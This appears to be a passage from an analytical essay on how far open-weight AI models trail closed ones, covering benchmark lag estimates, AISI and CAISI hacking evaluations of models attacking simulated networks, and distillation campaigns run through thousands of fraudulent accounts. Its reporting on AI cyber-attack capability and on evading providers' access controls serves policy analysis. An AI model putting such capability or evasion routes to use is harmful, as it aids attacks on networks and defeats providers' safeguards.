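Restricted release also makes distillation harder, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. This matters most to a lab that worries about rivals catching up, as Anthropic has. When it launched Fable 5, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling users, although it told them when it downgraded them for other reasons. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the measure visible. It would have had little reason to risk its reputation this way if it had thought nobody could catch up.

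A lab might also adopt safeguards out of conviction, because it thinks preventing attacks is worthwhile even if it expects to be only four months ahead. Or the labs may not have thought about open models at all. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the LessWrong critique, attributes the gaps in Amodei's January essay to this kind of neglect. Neglect can't explain what Anthropic has done since July, when Amodei discussed open models at length, but it could explain many safeguards the company designed earlier. Given so many other explanations, 60% seems a reasonable guess for how often an unsure lab would restrict a dangerous model, and the true figure might well be higher.

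### gpt-oss and the July letter

OpenAI acts like a company with little to fear from open models. It published gpt-oss in August 2025 and signed the open letter supporting open weights in July 2026.

The history of gpt-oss suggests otherwise. Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed* recounts that on 31 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Gpt-oss followed that summer. State of AI places it a tier below the frontier, and argues that labs which keep their best weights closed may lose developers and foreign users to models built elsewhere. OpenAI could publish a weaker model to win some of them back without giving away anything its paying customers wanted. That would make equal sense whether its flagships are safely ahead or it is losing developers to Chinese models and wants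 to stop them leaving. Publishing a flagship would tell us more, because a lab is unlikely to give away its best product while it still expects to profit from being ahead.

The July letter committed the labs to even less. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft and others urged it in the letter not to restrict the technology. OpenAI and Google first abstained and then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks they gave up nothing by signing. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was mainly worried about officials deciding which models companies may offer. The letter, published on Microsoft's website, also asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to invest in shared datasets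 and tools. OpenAI would show striking confidence if it gave its competitors such help itself, but its signature doesn't oblige it to do so.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. The White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. The two labs' different responses to the letter probably reflect their politics more than their leads. If signing showed confidence in a lab's lead, refusing to sign would show a lack of it, yet Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to future computing.

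### Lobbying against distillation

Both labs have also asked the government for protection. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that they have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that OpenAI has warned about distillation in particular. OpenAI gave these warnings the same summer it signed a letter defending open models.

This lobbying is easier to explain if the labs think they need help to keep their lead. Amodei says that distillation keeps China closer than its chips alone would allow. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that 50% of labs confident in their lead and 80% of unsure ones would lobby this way. Someone who thought a lab was 50% likely to be confident should then lower that to 38% after seeing it lobby. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees a financial motive, because open models probably undermine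 the labs' enormous valuations.

The labs' conduct also has more innocent explanations. Amodei says he is worried about Chinese military power, and a shorter American lead would matter for that even if Anthropic lost no customers. OpenAI's warnings echo those of senior Trump officials, so they may also win the company some favour. A lab might also be confident in its lead because it expects the government to act, but then the lead depends on political decisions, and the lab has no special knowledge of those.

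Calls for a slower pace are similarly ambiguous. A lab with a long lead could slow down alone and stay ahead, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic probably has OpenAI and Google in mind as much as Moonshot. None of the three American companies has stayed ahead in paid models for long. So a lab may be sure that closed models will stay ahead of open ones but quite unsure that its own model will lead.

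### A commercial lead and a private capability

Even if the labs were plainly confident of staying ahead, they might only be confident of a lead long enough to make money. A closed lab makes money as long as its newest model is better than the free ones at work customers will pay for, so a permanent six-month lead would be enough. But such a lead would only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and few people seem to expect that open-weight models will never acquire them.

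The people who expect the lead to last don't expect it to keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models for long. Alexander says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In July 2026, Mowshowitz also thought abilities like those of Mythos would probably reach open models within a year. AISI found the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

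Alexander is calm about this because he expects governments to panic and ban open weights after the first serious harm. He thinks AI will make attacks somewhat more effective before it makes them catastrophic. On this view, the lead provides some months of warning, and a ban contains the danger. He concedes that because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast, a catastrophic attack might become possible before any smaller one provokes a ban.

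Anthropic's requests to governments also suggest that it doesn't expect dangerous capabilities to stay within closed labs. Amodei proposes safety tests that would include open-weight models, and he wants even China to take part. He would have no safety reason to include open-weight models if he thought only closed labs would ever have models capable of helping with a biological attack.

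## How far behind open-weight models are

Critics of closed labs and people who expect the labs' lead to last both measure that lead in months. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten because they are based on different tests and rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

The lag is usually calculated as the number of days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a single day. Gaps are hard to interpret because a point means something different on every scale. At the start of September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. By late November the gap was 18 points,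 with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Closed labs had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests that make up the index, so the two figures can't show how much further open-weight models fell behind.

### Why launch-day figures flatter open-weight models

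*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. It uses another Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December 2026 with 368 points. The table compares the best open-weight model overall with the best American one.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
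| Closed model that first reached it | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Lag when the weights came out | 64 days (4 November) | 175 days (1 December) |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |
| Gap to Fable 5.2 on 3 December | 31 points | 45 points |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release, although its score hadn't changed. The lag is measured from the date a closed model first matched Kimi's score of 337, so it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A new closed model doesn't change that date, so Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 immediately widened the gap in scores but didn't affect the lag.

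Launch-day figures therefore measure open-weight models' lag when it is smallest. Raschka's other launch-day lags are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If it did so on that date and nobody published a stronger open-weight model in between, the lag would have grown from 95 days to 194 by 3 November, then dropped to 64 the next day. It would have averaged about 145 days, nearly five months, over the 100 days before the drop. Other open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, did come out in the meantime, so the true average may have been lower.

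The launch-day figure also describes only the highest level that the new model reaches. On the same assumptions, closed models could have had a capability slightly beyond K3's since late April, and it would have become public only with K3.1 Pro, more than six months later. A capability at the level of Fable 5.1 became public after about two months. No open-weight model has reached more than 337 points, so the lag for capabilities above that level can't be measured yet. All published lags are backward-looking in this way, showing how old the abilities of today's best open-weight model are. Predicting when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 requires assuming that the future will resemble the past.

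### The main measurements

Several organisations have estimated the gap by other methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Lyptus Research estimated the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need (reported by The Decoder).

| Source | What it measured | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
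| Epoch AI | General ability (ECI), daily average | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI | General ability (ECI), daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, fitted to METR's data | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November and December 2026 | 64 days, then 93 |
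| AISI | Hacking | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Length of hacking task | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's general figure of four months avoids the launch-day problem by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

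The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But each score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results, and a difference of two points could be chance. So Epoch redraws its set of results at random many times and recalculates both models' scores each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these draws, Epoch treats it as having caught up. This rule is generous to open-weight models, since one that scores lower in 94 draws out of 100 still counts as having caught up. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months.

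Mozilla's estimate starts from the work of METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. On Mozilla's fit, the length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that they can manage tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models can. But Mozilla also finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level in about eleven months. That would be a remarkable thing to conclude from what Mozilla itself labels a "simplified reproduction", and it is a reason not to lean on the two growth rates.

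Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. It also notes that the comparison is between models running on hosted services. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. Someone who can't rent a large cluster is therefore further behind than any figure in the table suggests.

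### Hacking

Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the most published measurements of lag.

AISI used two kinds of test. One consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

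The other test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

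The network test shows that a short lag in time can accompany a large gap in capability. GLM-5.2 was less than seven months behind, but the strongest closed models had meanwhile moved far ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

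The first indication came a few weeks later, when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. The two institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards and tested all the models on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages.

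| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The percentage for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but closed only a small part of the gap with the American models. The institutes don't say how many months behind K3 was. K3 was also further behind in hacking than you would expect from its general scores. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block it.

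K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The test has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access.

If Moonshot's own figures are right, the next step was much larger. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, close to the 76% that the leading American models averaged in July, and the model's weights came out a little over three months after that test. That lag in writing exploits would be shorter than any AISI has measured, but Moonshot may have run the benchmark differently, and ExploitBench covers only one part of hacking.

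Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length run of the network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared models in pairs on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI rented the open-weight models from other companies, so actual costs may differ.

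Open-weight models' low prices make up for some of the lag, because an attacker can try again. About 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one Opus run. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying works only where failure has no consequences. In a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. Retrying also doesn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

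### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind closed models, depending on who chose the tests. DeepSeek's own figures showed it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. In its statistical model, each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

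p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields. It expressed ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

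The individual results show where the difference arose.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 63% |
| Translating programs (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the well-known public tests but fell far behind on the two that developers couldn't have practised on. Open-weight models in 2026 showed the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, trailing by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. This is most likely because their developers tune them harder to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI also suspects. Test questions can leak into the training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a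 model until its scores on the famous tests go up. Either way, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

Poor hosting could produce the same pattern. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and rent an open-weight model from another company, which may run it with faulty settings that lower its scores on private tests. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on machines it had rented itself, used the recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions. It still found an eight-month lag, so hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference there.

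CAISI isn't disinterested either. Its parent agency, NIST, calls CAISI a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open with closed, though the two comparisons are similar in practice because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also compares models by country and puts China's best six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

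Open-weight models don't always do worse on unfamiliar tests. In November 2026 the Israeli security firm A Security built new web applications, planted flaws in them and had seven models look for the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model in the test, each found 86% per run, so the open-weight models did not lag on this test. But none of the five closed models came from Anthropic, and safeguards may have lowered the closed models' scores. The two government institutes had switched safeguards off for their tests. A Security also had to change the company that hosted DeepSeek after problems in earlier runs, so hosting sometimes matters.

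Evaluators can also underestimate a model if, for example, they give it poor tools or too little time to reason. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the length of hacking task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind. An attacker who spends the savings from a cheap open-weight model on longer runs might therefore do better than a comparison at equal token budgets suggests.

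Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found a lag of four to five months on its separate tasks and about seven months or more on the network attack. One reason may be that long tasks require a model to keep track of a lot of material. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text. The lag also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning that involves working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

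Finally, every lag in the table is measured from when a closed model becomes available for testing, but the labs have their models earlier than that. Some of the strongest models never go on general sale. Raschka and Epoch both give this as a reason the true lead may be longer.

The measured lag is too short when open models are tuned to public tests or closed labs have models they haven't released, and too long when open models are poorly hosted or tested with too little effort. For general ability, six months is a more realistic estimate than the three or four in the headlines, because Epoch's own stricter rule gives six and CAISI's less familiar tests give eight. For hacking, the best-supported range is four to seven months, since AISI, Lyptus and Epoch all get estimates in that range using different methods.

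### Trend or noise

Measurements differ on whether open-weight models are catching up. The general lag measured by Epoch rose from three months to four, while the hacking lag measured by AISI fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, put the capability gap at 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August, close to zero in February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and 3.3 points in mid-2026. The gap in this series has narrowed since January 2024 but widened since February 2025, so the trend depends on the starting date.

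Most of these changes are smaller than the swings within a single release cycle. In the example of the two Kimi models, the lag went from 95 days to 194 and then to 64 in a little over three months. Two snapshots from different points in a cycle like this can differ by four months even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Epoch's averages smooth out these swings, but the rise from three months to four comes from comparing an average over almost three years with one over five months. In points, the gap rose from about 7 to 8, with a margin of error of 7 to 11 on the later figure.

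AISI's result is the best evidence of a trend, because the institute measured a dangerous ability with its own tests in both years. But the 2026 figure depends on two open-weight models, and AISI compared them with closed models from before the jump in April. Epoch's figure of six to seven months for October, from a different set of tests, gives no sign that the lag has kept shrinking. There is also little sign yet that it is growing. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that tighter export controls and defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months, but K3.1 Pro had come out only weeks earlier, 64 days behind.

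Open-weight models have stayed several months behind closed ones since 2024 on most measures, even as models improved greatly. So far, the ups and downs in the lag look more like noise than a trend. When K3.1 Pro launched, the lag was among the smallest Raschka records, but a single release can't show that the lag is shrinking. A month later, it had already grown by almost half by his measure.

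## Whether developers with less computing power can keep up

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier even though most of their developers have far less computing power than the closed labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) puts the disadvantage at roughly tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A lab with less compute can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

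A lab with less compute can try to invent more efficient methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the output of its rivals' models. Each of these lets the lab do more with the compute it has, but they narrow the gap only if they help it more than they help labs with more compute. If a new algorithm halves training costs for every lab, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

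### Inventing better methods

Scarce computing power can make researchers inventive. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error with less computing power. Rich labs may also be more cautious about unproven methods, because a failure would waste a much larger training run.

But finding better methods takes compute too. Researchers must check that an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, and AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), also save more compute the larger the training run, so they benefit rich labs most. Those labs can also pay more for talent. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000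 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that the leaders are more likely than the followers to find better methods first.

### Copying other labs' methods

A follower can skip many of the failed experiments that preceded a discovery, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from only a rough description of the original. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much compute but scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

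DeepSeek's R1 came closer to the model it followed, OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out about a month after the full o1. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 142.3 for o1 and 135.2 for o1-preview, an earlier version. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek almost made up a tenfold difference in training compute. But reasoning models improved efficiency much more than most inventions do, so this was an unusually good opportunity to catch up. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models. If that is true, DeepSeek copied more than the idea of a reasoning model.

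Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the research. The leaders copy as well. Researchers move from poor labs to rich ones as well as the other way, and when an open-weight developer publishes its methods, Anthropic and OpenAI can use them.

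### How distillation works

Distillation is more one-sided because it lets a lab learn from a stronger model, and the leader has none to learn from. For example, a developer that wants its model to get better at repairing software can send thousands of faulty programs to a stronger model, the teacher. It collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards any that fail a check, such as running the repaired program. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

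At each point in an answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p is 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 90%, it is only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to approach similar problems as the teacher would.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher model gives to possible next tokens. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its developer doesn't reveal the necessary information. They can only train on the text the model produces.

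Even the text can save a lot of compute, because the teacher has already found the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to attempt a hard problem many times before it produces a good solution to learn from. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a developer can use a stronger model to remove errors from training data or to grade its own model's attempts. A strong grader is most useful when success is hard to check, for example when a model has translated a large program into another programming language.

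### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples (roughly four billion tokens). The table shows the distilled models' scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one science test (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
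| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the initial training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA, but at least a hundredfold on MATH. This difference suggests that no single test can show how much compute distillation saves in general.

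Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small mini models, which Epoch treats as distilled from larger ones, suggest a similar saving. They probably have several times fewer weights than the larger models, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, GPT-5 mini is almost six points behind GPT-5 on the ECI.

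From this evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower make up for a severalfold disadvantage in compute, but not a tenfold one. The guess is rough because one example is in tokens and the other in weights, and neither translates directly into compute. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Lambert gives another reason to expect a limited effect. The best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a developer can't use another company's model to do it. He also thinks a distilled model can surpass the one it learned from, as Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus after Anthropic had distilled Opus into it. But Anthropic had full access to Opus and enough compute to improve Sonnet further, while Moonshot has only Claude's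 outputs and far fewer chips.

Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the models and the data. Comparing companies might offer some evidence. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned his researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is weak for the amount of compute that went into it. This is consistent with distillation helping a lot, but it is only a guess about a single model.

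### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records of the requests, and that some of these records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that had run from 22 April to 5 June, according to a letter seen by Reuters.

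Lambert estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applied to each company, his assumption gives the following totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

The three companies in the February accusation had therefore done very different things. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He says the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts that distillation is "a crucial factor" in the abilities of Chinese models. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models.

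IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry institute, says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Chinese officials have also called distillation an ordinary technique, but they told American officials in July that they would act on proven theft.

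In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. The published figures don't show how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and traced a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

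The American labs have a commercial interest in these claims, and nobody has published the account records that would let outsiders check them. But Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University report turning about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. So it is well established that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how much they gain. CNAS argue that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to distil on this scale if it weren't worthwhile. They are probably right, but text from Claude is cheap compared with training a model, so distilling could be worthwhile even if it saved only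 a little compute.

### A formula for the lag

The two estimates, a tenfold disadvantage and a several-fold saving, refine the simple rule under which the lag depends only on R, the leaders' compute divided by the followers', and on how fast compute grows. If copying and distillation make the followers' compute go e times as far, growth only has to make up a factor of R/e. With g as the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which counts better methods and data as well as chips, this gives

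lag in years = ln(R/e) / ln(g).

With R = 10, e = 3 and g = 15, the lag is 5.3 months. Without any saving from copying (e = 1), it is 10.2 months, so a threefold saving would cut the lag by almost half.

R comes from Epoch's comparison of company spending. The true figure could well be higher, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With R = 20, the lag would be 8.4 months. Setting e at 3 is one reading of Epoch's "several-fold" saving. The value of g is an assumption, which would hold if, for example, each year labs used five times as much compute and better methods tripled what each unit of compute could do. The table shows how much the lag depends on e and g when R is 10.

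| Yearly growth in effective compute | No saving | Threefold saving | Sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17.2 months | 9.0 months | 3.8 months |
| 15 times | 10.2 months | 5.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 50 times | 7.1 months | 3.7 months | 1.6 months |

A lag of 5.3 months is close to the measured lag for general ability, but that doesn't confirm the formula. Other inputs give the same lag, such as a sixfold saving and effective compute that grows only 3.2-fold a year. Since nobody has measured e or g well, anyone can choose values that match the measured lag.

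The formula also assumes that the leaders' and followers' effective compute grow at the same rate. If the leaders' grew fifteenfold a year and the followers' only tenfold, the lag would lengthen by about two months every year. Copying also cannot reduce the lag to zero, although the formula allows it when e equals R, because a follower has to wait until there is something to copy. But it may not have to wait for a whole new training run. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

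### Chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and these export controls raise R. If g is 15, each tripling of R adds about five months to the lag in the formula. If the leaders had thirty times as much compute as the followers, a follower with a threefold saving would be about ten months behind.

Epoch AI thinks the gap in total compute hasn't changed much so far, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. It expects little narrowing before 2028 or 2029. American labs will soon have data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese labs face export controls and depend on a less advanced domestic chip industry. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

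Chinese labs can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. If Moonshot had many banned chips, its disadvantage in compute was smaller than its official supply would suggest, and it needed distillation less. But it turned away new subscribers, which suggests that it was still short of chips.

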